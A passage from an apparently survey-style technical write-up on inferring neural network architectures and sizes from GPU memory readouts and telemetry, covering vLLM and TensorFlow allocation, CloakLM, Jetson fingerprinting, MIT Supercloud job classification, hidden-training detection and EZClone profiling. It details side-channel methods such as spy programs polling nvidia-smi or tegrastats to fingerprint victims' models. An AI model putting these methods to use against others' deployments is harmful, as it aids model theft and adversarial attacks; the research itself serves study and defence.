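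The footprint falls less often. In one of youkaichao's tests, a GPU with 80 GB of memory could not satisfy a request for 70 GiB because PyTorch was holding a 60 GiB segment that it no longer used. PyTorch returned all its unused segments to the driver and retried successfully. An observer would have seen the footprint fall by about 60 GiB and then rise by 70 GiB. They could have learned the size of one very large tensor from the rise, but the fall would have shown only how much memory happened to be idle.

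### Software that reserves most of the GPU

In TensorFlow, the footprint is normally close to the GPU's capacity. TensorFlow's *Use a GPU* explains that a program maps nearly all the memory of every GPU visible to it, which reduces fragmentation. One example in the guide multiplies two small matrices on a machine with four Tesla T4 GPUs. The matrices and their product contain 16 numbers, or 64 bytes, but TensorFlow's log shows 13,638 MB for the GPU that did the multiplication and 13,756 MB for each of the others. An observer who saw only the footprint could not distinguish the example network from this multiplication or tell which GPU was running it.

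A programmer can change this by turning on memory growth. TensorFlow then starts with very little memory and extends its region as the program needs more. It doesn't release memory, so the readout shows the highest demand so far, including activations and scratch space. A rise long after start-up is more likely to come from a larger batch than from a change in the network. A programmer can instead set a fixed limit, such as 1,024 MB, which bounds the footprint, but an observer still can't tell how much of it the network uses.

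Language-model servers also reserve memory, but they do so because a larger key-value cache lets them process more text at once. vLLM therefore gives the cache whatever memory the model leaves over. Its gpu_memory_utilization setting limits the total fraction of GPU memory it may use. The default was 0.9 in an earlier version. It is now 1.0 with what vLLM calls the extensible key-value cache, which is normally on for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and 0.92 without it.

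Suppose an operator runs a model with 8 billion parameters in a 16-bit format on a GPU with 80 GB, with the setting at 0.92. The weights take 16 GB, and vLLM's total comes to about 73.6 GB. If the operator switches to a model with 14 billion parameters, the weights take 28 GB, but the total is still about 73.6 GB. Only the division between weights and cache has changed, and an outside readout doesn't show that division. Anyone could predict the total from the GPU and the setting alone.

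Users regularly encounter this gap. In the discussion *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a user reported that loading Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, used around 23 GB. The weights should take about 14 GB at 16 bits, and a reply attributed the rest to the cache. An observer who divided 23 GB by two bytes per parameter would estimate 11.5 billion parameters, 64% too many.

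The error is much larger in *Which arguments affect GPU memory*, a forum thread about a model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each. The weights take 7 to 8 GB. The user had divided the model among four Intel GPUs with 16 GB each, and each had more than 15 GB in use. Dividing the total by half a byte per parameter would give an estimate of over 120 billion parameters.

An observer who is already polling when the server starts can learn more. With the extensible cache, vLLM initially reserves only a range of addresses for the cache, which takes no physical memory. It loads the model, warms up and records CUDA graphs, which are sequences of kernels that the GPU can replay. It then allocates physical memory for the cache based on how much is free. In the example above, the footprint should therefore level off somewhat above 16 GB for the smaller model, or somewhat above 28 GB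 for the larger one, before it jumps to nearly the full GPU.

That level is a usable estimate of the model's size. If the context, the recorded graphs and the scratch space came to 2 GB, the observer would estimate 9 billion parameters for the model with 8 billion. This follows from the order of steps in vLLM's documentation, which includes no test of it. The observer can estimate only the model's size, unless they manage to separate the individual memory requests while the model loads.

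The footprint stays level after start-up, so an observer who missed this sequence has to wait for a restart. If the operator sets the cache to a fixed number of bytes, the footprint does vary with the model, and an observer who knows that number can subtract it.

The default of 1.0 can prevent a spy on the same GPU from calling cudaMemGetInfo, because a program needs memory for a CUDA context before it can make that call. If vLLM has already taken all the free memory, a spy that starts later may not get enough. However, vLLM advises operators to choose a lower value when other processes share the GPU, so a GPU that a spy can share should have some memory left. A spy that is allowed to use NVML avoids the problem, because NVML can report memory use without a CUDA context.

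### Predicting memory use, and the inverse problem

Researchers have put a lot of work into the opposite task, predicting how much memory a known network will need. They want to keep training jobs from running out of GPU memory and crashing, and to keep schedulers from leaving expensive hardware idle by overestimating the need.

DNNMem (2020) is an early method for estimating a network's peak GPU memory use. According to *LLMem* (2024), it goes through the network's operations one at a time, adding up the tensors still in use, the new tensors the operation requires, and the memory held by the CUDA context and the allocator. The highest total is the peak. An accurate estimate requires knowing the network, the batch size and how the allocator behaves.

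*Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis* (2025), which introduces a method called VeritasEst, argues that DNNMem relies on a fixed description of the network and ignores the programmer's own code, which can change the sequence of memory requests. It makes the same criticism of TBEM, which combines a fixed description with test runs on a GPU. It also reviews SchedTune, which uses machine learning to predict peak memory from features of the model and the GPU. According to the paper, only DNNMem and VeritasEst account for the allocator.

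*xMem* (2025) uses a CPU to estimate how much memory a training job will need on a GPU. To check its estimates, it ran the jobs and sampled the GPU's total allocated memory through NVML every millisecond. It also tested whether jobs ran out of memory when limited to the predicted amount. An outside observer could read something close to the same measurement, but would have to infer the training program from it, whereas *xMem* starts with the program and predicts the memory.

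Even perfect prediction would not make that possible, because many networks need the same amount of memory. Return to the example network, and suppose the observer knows that it has 784 inputs, 10 outputs and two hidden layers of unknown width. If the hidden widths are $h_1$ and $h_2$, the number of parameters is

$$P = 785\,h_1 + h_1 h_2 + 11\,h_2 + 10$$

With $P$ equal to 535,818, this equation has only two solutions in positive whole numbers. The true network has widths of 512 and 256, and the other solution has widths of 336 and 784. An observer who already knows this much about the design can therefore use the exact total to narrow the widths to two candidates.

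An error of 1% removes that advantage, because about 44,000 pairs of hidden widths give a parameter count within 1% of the true one. There are many more candidates if the observer doesn't know the number of layers or the input size. PyTorch's rounding produces a far larger error in this example, since 2 MiB of parameters shows up as 22 MiB. Fingerprinting tolerates such errors much better, because the observer can measure every candidate under the same allocator.

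### What CloakLM hides

CloakLM disguises how a model is laid out in GPU memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) designed it to defend against attackers who obtain the contents of that memory or intercept data on PCIe, the link between a server's processor and its GPU. They assume that the machine's operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers are trustworthy. An observer who reads nvidia-smi is therefore a different kind of attacker from those CloakLM was designed to stop.

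PyTorch and vLLM normally place each of a model's tensors in neighbouring pages of GPU memory and store the layers in order. Someone who copies the raw memory can use this regularity to find where one layer ends and the next begins.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order, so neighbouring addresses no longer belong to neighbouring layers. It scatters each tensor across non-adjacent 2 MB physical pages, and can do so again while the model runs. It also sends harmless extra traffic over the PCIe link, which slows down anyone trying to copy the memory that way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges backed by adjacent physical pages fell from 91% to about 2%.

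To test CloakLM, Jain and colleagues copied the GPU's memory and tried to put the pages back in the right order. This took about eight hours for 16 layers (11 GB) of a Llama model without CloakLM, but with it they could not reorder even a 64 MB model in that time. They also simulated an attack on PCIe traffic against a small image classifier. They obtained an exact copy when there was no defence, but putting the layers in random order reduced the copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, the level of chance for two classes.

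These results concern the theft of weights. Jain and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture, and they state that the defence does not depend on keeping it secret. Their reason is that architectures can often be inferred from memory traces and other signals, for which they cite several earlier works. One of these is "Rendered Insecure", although its attack on a neural network recovered only the width of the input layer.

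CloakLM doesn't change the memory footprint, so a readout of total memory would give the same figure with or without it. A tensor moved to different physical pages still needs the same number of pages, and Jain and colleagues report that the remapping takes no additional memory.

CloakLM's effect on the allocation trace is less clear. It allocates the physical pages before it copies any weights to the GPU, so an observer who polls free memory might see one large drop instead of a series of tensor-sized steps. Jain and colleagues did not test this.

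Random order alone would not protect the architecture from someone who sees the size of each tensor. Suppose the example network's six requests arrive shuffled. The 40-byte bias can belong only to the 10,240-byte weight matrix, because dividing the size of either other matrix by 40 doesn't give a whole number of inputs. The remaining biases and matrices can be paired in two ways, but only one produces a chain in which every layer's outputs match the next layer's inputs, so the observer recovers the full network.

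A language model's design is even easier to infer in this situation, because the model usually repeats one kind of layer many times. If 32 tensors have the same unusual size, the model probably has 32 such layers, regardless of their order. To hide the sizes as well, an operator would have to round or merge the requests, as PyTorch does for small tensors, or reserve the memory in advance.

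## Recognising model families from total memory use on Jetson devices

In 2022, Patwari and colleagues fingerprinted networks on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and robots, despite PyTorch's rounding and merging. They identified an image classifier's architecture family from the machine's total memory use and the load on its processors. Their accuracy was 99% when their training data included the exact model being identified and 87.2% when it included only other members of the family.

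A Jetson's CPU and GPU share one main memory (RAM), so its total RAM use includes the network and everything else that is running. According to a reply in *How to use tegrastats to track gpu usage on drive orin*, the standard monitoring tool shows this total but can't separate the GPU's share from the CPU's.

### The trace and the classifier

That tool is tegrastats, which comes preinstalled on Jetson boards. According to NVIDIA's *Tegrastats Utility*, it reports the RAM in use in megabytes and the load on each CPU core and the GPU, once a second by default. Patwari and colleagues ran it without administrator rights and set the interval to 1 millisecond, but readings arrived about every 1.6 milliseconds. The spy program in "Rendered Insecure" read free memory about 27 times as often and in finer steps.

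The attacker needs to run a program on the victim's board, either through a remote login or inside a malicious application. Before the attack, they buy a board of the same type, run well-known models on it and record the traces. Patwari and colleagues assumed that the victim's board runs one network at a time and nothing else, and that this network belongs to a family on the attacker's list.

The first experiments used a Jetson Nano with 4 GB of memory. Each run loaded an image, loaded a trained model from PyTorch's public collection and classified the image. The features were total RAM use, GPU load and load on each of the four CPU cores. They excluded temperature because a board is still warm from one job when the next begins.

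The researchers kept only the middle 8 seconds of each trace, or about 5,000 readings, because their classifier needed traces of equal length. Accuracy levelled off at trace lengths of 7 to 8 seconds and was much lower below 3 seconds. A Jetson Nano needs far less time to classify one image, so most of the trace probably shows the program starting up and loading the model. An attacker who starts recording after the victim's model has loaded would have much less useful data.

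Patwari and colleagues then rescaled each series so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, because the operating system's own memory use varies. Rescaling also removes the size of the network's footprint. For example, rises from 1,200 to 1,300 MB and from 1,200 to 1,700 MB both become a rise from 0 to 1. The classifier therefore works from the shape of the trace (when memory rises, how steeply, and where it levels off).

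The classifier was a time-series forest, a kind of random forest that calculates simple statistics, such as the mean and slope, over many intervals of a series and passes them to decision trees. It used 200 trees for each of three series (RAM, GPU load and CPU load) and combined the results into one answer.

### Known models and unseen variants

The main dataset had 400 traces from each of eight families: VGG, ResNet, SqueezeNet, DenseNet, ShuffleNet, Inception, MobileNet and AlexNet. Patwari and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. The 99% accuracy comes from this test, where random guessing would score 12.5%.

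RAM use was the best single feature at 98.3%, followed by GPU load at 94.2% and CPU load at 89.2%. But for models in the training data, an attacker could have done nearly as well without RAM use.

The second test used variants that were missing from the training data. For example, the classifier had trained on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and had to label ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 as ResNets. Only five families had spare variants, with 100 traces each. Accuracy was 87.2% with all features and 89.8% with just RAM and CPU load. Every feature combination that included RAM did clearly better than those without it, and GPU load alone did worst.

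This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the unseen VGG, ResNet and DenseNet variants all have depths between those of variants in the training data.

Patwari and colleagues repeated both tests on two more powerful boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. They recorded new traces and trained a new classifier for each board. The results therefore show that the method works on other boards, but not that a classifier trained on one board works on another.

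| Board and test | RAM | GPU load | CPU load | RAM and GPU | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier NX, known models | 98.6% | 94.5% | 83.2% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Xavier NX, unseen variants | 76.8% | 79.0% | 65.2% | 86.6% | 79.8% |
| TX2, known models | 99.7% | 97.5% | 90.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| TX2, unseen variants | 88.8% | 60.6% | 89.6% | 93.4% | 95.6% |

For unseen variants, GPU load alone did slightly better than RAM alone on the Xavier NX, and CPU load alone did slightly better on the TX2. Adding RAM to GPU and CPU load still raised accuracy, from 77.2% to 79.8% on the Xavier NX and from 82.0% to 95.6% on the TX2. RAM's weakness on the Xavier NX came mainly from the classifier labelling DenseNets as ResNets, because the two families' memory traces look alike on that board.

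### TensorFlow and retrained models

With TensorFlow instead of PyTorch, accuracy on the Jetson Nano was 99.1% for known models and 94.0% on the second test. This task was easier because it had only four families. The larger models, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101, ran out of memory on the 4 GB board. The paper lists DenseNet-201 in both the training data and the second test set, so the 94.0% may include a variant seen in training.

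TensorFlow reserves nearly all GPU memory by default, which should make the traces more alike. Patwari and colleagues don't say whether they changed that setting, and they report TensorFlow results only for all the features together. Those results may depend heavily on the CPU and GPU loads.

Developers often adapt a public model by transfer learning, keeping most of its weights and retraining the last few layers for a new task. To imitate this, Patwari and colleagues gave each network a new last layer with ten outputs and ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used the original classifier, which they had trained only on the unmodified models. Accuracy was 71.7% for variants whose unmodified versions were in the training data and 82.4% for the others.

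The unseen variants scored higher mostly because only the first test included AlexNet, which the classifier never labelled correctly. Inception couldn't process the small images, which left seven families. If each had the same number of traces, accuracy on the six other than AlexNet was about 84%.

### Interference from a second program

The assumption that nothing else is running matters a lot. Patwari and colleagues tested it by running a second program that repeatedly encrypted and decrypted a block of data, which made total RAM use fluctuate by roughly the size of the block. They had trained the classifier only on traces without this interference.

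| Data in the second program | Known models | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| No second program | 99% | 87.2% |
| 10 MB | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| 50 MB | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| 100 MB | 16.9% | 21.4% |

At 100 MB the attack practically failed. A classifier that gave every trace the same label would score 12.5% on the first test and could score 20% on the second, which had only five families.

Larger networks were harder to hide. The classifier could still recognise AlexNet and the VGG networks with fluctuations of 50 MB. A VGG network's weights take up more than 500 MB as 32-bit numbers, so a 50 MB fluctuation changes the shape of its trace relatively little.

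Encryption also changes the CPU loads and slows the victim down, which stretches the trace. Since the classifier used all the features, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from memory alone.

These figures also don't show how well deliberate noise would work as a defence. Unlike the "Rendered Insecure" team, Patwari and colleagues did not retrain their classifier to allow for the interference. They suggest that a better-prepared attacker could do so, or could detect and discard noisy traces. They also argue that a second program with such heavy memory use is unlikely on a board as small as the Nano, because it would slow the network too much.

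The same program can produce different memory traces even when no second program is running. In the forum thread *Measuring per-process memory usage in xavier*, a user reported that starting a program after a reboot raised total memory use from about 1 GB to 7 GB. After the system had been on for a while, total use was already about 5 GB before the program started, and it again rose to about 7 GB. A respondent explained that the driver keeps memory for a time to speed up the next allocation. Rescaling corrects for the higher starting point, but it can't recover the part of the rise that is missing because the program reused memory the driver had kept.

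Patwari and colleagues propose restricting tegrastats to administrators. That alone would not hide total memory use, because Linux normally lets any user read it from the system file /proc/meminfo.

### What knowing the family is worth to an attacker

The victim in the DeepFool test described earlier was DenseNet-121, retrained on CIFAR-10. Patwari and colleagues used several sets of substitute networks. For each set, they altered 6,000 images, split equally among the networks in the set, and then gave the altered images to the victim.

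The victim's accuracy fell from about 83% to between 51% and 64% when the substitutes came from other families. It fell to 52% or 54% when one of the three substitutes was a DenseNet, and to 28% when all three were. Knowing the family therefore increased the drop in accuracy from at most 32 percentage points to 55.

The all-DenseNet set included DenseNet-121, so the attacker had the victim's exact design for a third of the images. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A mixed set of DenseNet-201, ResNet-152 and MobileNetV2 cut the victim's accuracy to 52%. If the ResNet and MobileNet images were as effective as the average for their families, the victim classified only about 36% of the DenseNet-201 images correctly, which would make a different member of the right family a much better substitute than a network from another family.

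The test assumed that the attacker had already identified the family correctly. With an unseen variant on a Jetson Nano, the classifier would misclassify the family about one time in eight, and the attacker would then do no better than if they had guessed the wrong family.

### Layer sizes and networks outside the list

The attack was designed to identify a model's family, not its layer sizes. An attacker who learned that the victim was a ResNet would still have to work out whether it had 18 layers or 152. Readings in whole megabytes every 1.6 milliseconds are also too coarse to separate most layers of a small image network, and PyTorch merges many of the memory requests before the readings are taken.

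Patwari and colleagues suggest that total memory use can reveal a model's complexity, citing earlier research that found a roughly linear relationship between a network's parameter count and its memory use. Their experiment does not test this, because rescaling removed the megabyte figures. An attacker who kept those figures might also be able to estimate the model's size, and so narrow down the variant.

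The classifier chose from a list of candidates, with no option for "none of these", which made the task much easier. Patwari and colleagues left networks outside the list to future work. The PyTorch models came from one public library, ran through the same code and processed images in nearly the same way. Many of the families also differ greatly in design.

Researchers have recovered more from Jetson boards by measuring physical signals. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) distinguished 15 well-known image networks running on a Jetson Nano by the board's electromagnetic radiation. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes recovering weights and biases from a Jetson Nano and a newer Orin Nano, also using electromagnetic measurements. These attacks need equipment close to the board, whereas Patwari and colleagues needed only an ordinary user's access.

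### Newer boards and language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the RAM experiment on the newer Orin and Thor boards, or with language models. Both generations still provide the RAM readout through tegrastats, which NVIDIA's current documentation describes as preinstalled and shows running without administrator rights.

The other features have changed on Thor. In the forum thread *Tegrastats can't display gpu utilization*, NVIDIA's support staff said that tegrastats can't report GPU load there because Thor uses a different driver, and that users should get it from nvidia-smi instead. They also said that nvidia-smi would report memory use for each process starting with JetPack 7.1. If an ordinary user can read that figure for the victim's process, a second program would interfere much less with the trace.

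When a Thor's GPU is partitioned with MIG, tegrastats still reports one memory total for the whole machine, and each partition lists all 125,809 MB as its own memory, according to a June 2026 discussion in *Can we fix the number of GPU Cores used during a TensorRT*. A program that can run tegrastats on the board would therefore get a total that includes other partitions' allocations.

The closest work on language models uses signals other than total memory use. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) identified the families of eight language models with 95% accuracy and of eight vision models with 91.25%. All were transformers, networks built around attention layers. They used GPU power and temperature, which an ordinary user can read through nvidia-smi, and ran their main tests on an A40, a datacentre GPU with its own memory. They let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording,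 which avoids the leftover heat that had led Patwari and colleagues to reject temperature. A post on the forum LessWrong, *estimating llm training flops on the nvidia jetson orin nano*, used power and memory-controller activity to estimate the amount of computation in small training runs, with an average error of 4.5%. It does not cover model identification. Other researchers have classified training jobs from datacentre logs that include memory use.

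The 2022 method might need changes to tell language models apart. Many of these models stack dozens of nearly identical layers, so their memory use may rise in much the same steady way as they load. Rescaling would also remove the difference in footprint that most clearly separates a model with 1 billion parameters from one with 8 billion.

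## Recognising training jobs from a datacentre's GPU logs

A datacentre's operator can log the GPU memory use of every job without planting a spy program. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used such logs to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training. The best classifier was right 93% of the time. It also used readings of GPU activity, temperature and power, and the team did not test how much of the accuracy came from the memory data.

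### The logs and the labelled jobs

The logs came from TX-Gaia, a computing cluster at MIT. Its GPU section has 224 machines, each with two 32 GB NVIDIA V100 GPUs. According to *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), the cluster's scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, starts the monitoring tool nvidia-smi when a job begins and stops it when the job ends. Every 100 milliseconds, the tool records the state of each GPU assigned to the job.

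This is about 60 times slower than the sampling in the Jetson study, and far too slow to separate most memory requests. But the operator's log covers each GPU separately, and the scheduler's records show when the job started and which GPUs it had. A second program is therefore less likely to spoil the trace than on a Jetson.

The full dataset covers more than a million jobs, most of them unlabelled. To get labelled examples, the team ran 3,430 training jobs of their own, using 26 well-known networks. Twenty of these process images: nine versions of U-Net (which marks out regions of an image), six of ResNet, three of VGG and two of Inception. Two more, BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, process text, and the other four process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Many jobs used several GPUs, and each GPU produced its own time series, so the team's jobs produced more than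 17,000 series.

Each series has seven columns: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power draw. Free and used memory give nearly the same information, because they add up to the GPU's nearly constant capacity. Memory utilisation measures memory activity, not the amount in use.

### The task and the baseline classifiers

For the challenge, Tang and colleagues cut a window of about 60 seconds from each series, which gave 540 readings per column. They took the first minute, the middle minute or a random minute, and repeated the random draw five times. They trained the classifier on 80% of the windows and tested it on identifying the network in the rest. Always guessing the most common network would be correct about 7% of the time.

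A window contains 3,780 numbers, so the team tried two ways of condensing it. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), replaces the readings with a few hundred weighted sums that preserve most of their variation. The second keeps only 28 numbers. If $m_{ti}$ is the reading in column $i$ at time $t$, after scaling to make the columns comparable, these numbers are

$$c_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{540} m_{ti}\,m_{tj}$$

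There are seven for a column multiplied by itself and 21 for pairs of different columns. The paper calls them variances and covariances.

| Classifier | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, PCA | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| Support vector machine, 28 numbers | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6–71.7% |
| Random forest, PCA | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Random forest, 28 numbers | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
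| LSTM, all readings | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| XGBoost, 28 numbers | – | – | 88.5% |

A support vector machine draws boundaries between classes, XGBoost builds decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and an LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The random forest did best on the middle minute, even though the 28 numbers do not depend on the order of the readings. It could learn how much memory a job used and how that varied alongside power or utilisation, but not when the memory rose or fell, which the Jetson classifier relied on.

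These accuracies may be too high. Each job had about five GPU series, and the paper does not say whether the team kept a job's series together when it split the data into training and test sets. GPUs that train one network together usually do much the same work at the same time, so their logs look alike. If the team split the series at random, a test series from a five-GPU job would almost always have a near-copy in the training data. The classifier could then succeed by recognising the particular job, which would not help with a new job that trains the same network.

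### How much the memory columns contributed

The only direct evidence is a ranking of the 28 numbers by their importance to XGBoost. The top one combined GPU utilisation with what the paper calls "CPU % Utilization". The challenge data have no CPU column, so this label is probably a mistake, perhaps for memory utilisation. The other two in the top three were GPU utilisation alone and power draw alone. Neither the amount of memory used nor the amount free was in the top three.

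This suggests that memory size mattered less than activity and power, but it doesn't establish how much less. Used and free memory carry almost the same information, so a classifier can rely on either one, which may make each look less important than the two are together. Measuring their combined contribution would require removing both columns and retraining the classifier. Neither Tang and colleagues nor the later entry described below reported such a test.

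A network's memory use is often nearly constant once training is under way, while power and utilisation rise and fall with each training step. The constant level can identify a network if it differs between networks, and the formula above can preserve it because it doesn't subtract the job's average. But if the jobs ran in TensorFlow with its default settings, the level would be close to 32 GB for every network, and the classifier would have to use the other columns.

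An operator could also use the same logs to set an upper limit on a network's size. Training with Adam and 32-bit numbers takes at least 16 bytes per parameter, so a network trained this way with 30 GB on each of eight GPUs has at most 15 billion parameters. The true number could be far lower, because activations or idle reserved memory may fill much of the space, or each GPU may hold its own copy of the network. The challenge did not include size estimation.

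### Which networks the classifiers confused

Tang and colleagues give only overall accuracies, so the paper doesn't show which networks the classifiers mixed up. The number of jobs per network rules out some possibilities, assuming each network's share of the GPU series matches its share of the jobs.

U-Nets made up 42% of the jobs. If the random forest had recognised every U-Net as a U-Net but guessed among the nine versions, its overall error would have been about 37%. Its actual error on the middle minute was 7%, so it must have told most of the versions apart. Guessing among the ResNets or among the VGGs would each have produced an error of about 11%, which is also too high. Guessing between the two Inception networks would alone have produced an error of about 7%, which is consistent with the actual error. The four graph networks were only 4% of the jobs, so the classifier could have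 missed all of them and still had an error of 7%.

An operator could therefore identify a specific version of a network, such as VGG-16 rather than VGG-19, whereas the Jetson attack aimed only to identify the family. The operator would still be fingerprinting the network rather than reconstructing it.

### The start of a job and steady training

Almost every classifier did worst on the first minute. The random forest that used the 28 numbers scored 81.8% on the first minute, compared with 93.0% on the middle minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs spend the first minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever the network.

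The classifiers used all seven columns together, so the results don't show whether the memory columns were more or less useful at the start of a job. They could be more useful there because a program makes most of its memory requests early. However, with a reading only every 100 milliseconds, many of these requests would merge, and a job that spends its first minute preparing data may not have built its network yet.

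Using the whole job worked better than using any single minute. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) divided each series into 100 or 1,000 equal parts and calculated the mean or standard deviation of each column in each part, so jobs of any length gave the same number of values. Their best classifiers reached at least 95%, compared with 90% when they used only consecutive readings from the middle of the job.

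They describe this as a 5% improvement on earlier work, but the gain over the best published result was nearer two percentage points, because Tang and colleagues had already reached 93.0% with the 28 numbers. The later team also divided the data by GPU series, using a method that balances the networks but can separate series from the same job.

An operator can summarise a whole job only after it has finished. That summary is enough for studying past use of the cluster, but it comes too late for deciding where to run the job or whether to stop it. When the classifier used readings from the start of a job, its accuracy depended heavily on how many it received. Weiss and colleagues left early identification to future work.

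### Scheduling and policy enforcement

The MIT team wanted to run the cluster more efficiently, not to copy anyone's network. Samsi and colleagues list scheduling, energy use, early detection of failures and detection of policy violations among the dataset's purposes. According to MIT News' *Taking a magnifying glass to data center operations*, recognising a job's type could help a datacentre match it with suitable hardware and notice faults or unauthorised use. The challenge set a target of 95% accuracy.

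On an ordinary cluster, an operator who wanted a user's network could usually copy it from the user's files. Logs are useful because nobody can inspect a million jobs by hand. They become a privacy problem when a customer wants to hide a network from the operator, although the operator may not still have such logs for a confidential guest.

Administrators of Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, collect similar logs. They record the memory used on every GPU every 10 seconds, and users can't change that rate. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) studied 75,703 Perlmutter jobs from one month. It sorted them by whether calculation or memory traffic limited their speed, and did not try to identify networks. It found that 55% of the jobs that had requested 80 GB GPUs never used more than half of the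 memory, which gives operators a practical reason to keep these records.

The MIT challenge seems to have produced few published results. In *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025) report that the challenge's workshop drew dozens of participants and that students worked on workload classification, but give no new accuracy figure.

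### Language models and jobs outside the training data

Every test job in the challenge trained one of the 26 networks in the classifier's training data, but an operator's users may train other networks. To handle those jobs, a classifier would need to be able to answer "none of these", which *Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload* (2022) calls open-set recognition. The published challenge results include no test of this ability.

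The best evidence on unfamiliar jobs comes from a simpler task, deciding whether a GPU is training a network. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier for this task, intended to help regulators find undeclared training runs. The classifier uses nine NVML readings taken once a second, including memory used, power and utilisation. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including training runs for language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the inference runs also used language models.

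The classifier was 98.2% accurate across the whole collection, and the researchers kept all the data from each run on the same side of the train-test split. They also trained it on all but one of the ordinary workloads and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each workload, and accuracy averaged 97.6%. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% for every model left out. Runs that the researchers had deliberately disguised were harder to classify.

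Rahman and Tajdari's deployed classifier uses memory differently in each of its two steps. The first step separates machine learning from other work, such as simulations and video processing, and relies heavily on absolute levels, including peak memory use. The second separates training from inference, and for this step they removed the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed to keep the classifier from memorising particular models and GPUs. The second step can still use changes in memory, such as how much memory use rises in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off.

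The level they removed is the reading most useful to an observer estimating a model's size. The classifier therefore recognises training in a model absent from its training data, but does not identify the model or show how large its layers are.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar result without using logs. A probe measured the power draw of an NVIDIA H200 from outside, and a classifier used these measurements to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The models included 17 language models, but the classifier did not have to tell them apart.

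As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether an operator's memory logs can distinguish one modern language model from another. *Energon* instead used power and temperature, recorded under controlled conditions. According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. It uses performance counters, and collecting them makes a program take at least 13 times as long, which rules out routine logging.

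New data could make such tests easier, though not for memory. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides labelled recordings of GPU power while language models are being fine-tuned or used, with settings varied systematically. It contrasts these recordings with the Supercloud data, which came from a mixture of users' jobs.

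## EZClone and InferNet: adding kernel records to memory evidence

Nobody retrained the MIT classifiers without their memory columns, but *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) ran that kind of test on a more detailed record, which lists the kernels a network runs as well as its memory operations. It identified 36 image networks with 100% accuracy, and removing the memory operations made almost no difference. A revised version, which calls the attack InferNet, found the same with more networks. Neither version tested memory operations alone, and the record did not include the memory footprint.

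### What an aggregate profile contains

The record came from nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler. EZClone used its aggregate mode, which keeps only summary figures, rather than its time-series mode, which lists every kernel and memory operation in order. For each kernel, the profile gives the number of calls, the total time, the share of overall time, and the average, shortest and longest call times. It gives the same figures for memory operations, such as copying data to the GPU, and for CUDA calls, such as cudaMalloc. It also summarises system readings, including clock speeds, temperature and power.

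The profile shows how long a memory operation took but not how many bytes it involved, so it contains neither the footprint nor the size of any allocation.

Even so, the totals reveal a lot about a network. In one published profile, GoogLeNet, an image classifier, processed ten images, and a kernel for batch normalisation, a rescaling step, ran 570 times, or 57 times per image. PyTorch's GoogLeNet follows each convolutional layer with batch normalisation, so the runs per image match its 57 convolutional layers exactly.

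The number of memory copies also reflects the network's layers. InferNet's profile of GoogLeNet contains 354 copies to the GPU. PyTorch stores six tensors for each of the 57 convolutional layers and its batch normalisation, and two for the final dense layer, which makes 344. The ten input images account for the rest. The profile of RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, contains 302 copies, which matches 24 layers of 12 tensors, four more tensors for the input stage, and ten inputs.

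Copying took 74 times as long for RoBERTa (286 milliseconds) as for GoogLeNet (3.9 milliseconds), and RoBERTa has about 59 times as many parameters, so copy time could give a rough estimate of a model's size. This comparison is calculated from the published profiles, and neither version of the work tested copy time as an attack.

A spy that polls free memory would see much less of this. In EZClone's GoogLeNet profile, the program called cudaMalloc only 35 times, because PyTorch merges its memory requests.

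Kernel records also indicate the type of operation, which memory sizes do not. In the earlier example, a tensor of 401,408 numbers could belong to a dense layer or to a convolutional layer with 512 filters. Convolutions and matrix multiplications run different kernels, so the kernel names would usually distinguish the two. NVIDIA's library may also choose a different kernel for 3-by-3 filters than for 5-by-5 filters.

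### Identifying 36 networks, then 60

For EZClone, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues recorded 50 profiles of each of the 36 image networks then in PyTorch's public collection. They used a Quadro RTX 8000 workstation GPU with no other program running on it. In each run, they loaded a network and processed ten blank images one at a time. They trained seven kinds of classifier on 38 profiles per network and tested them on the other 12.

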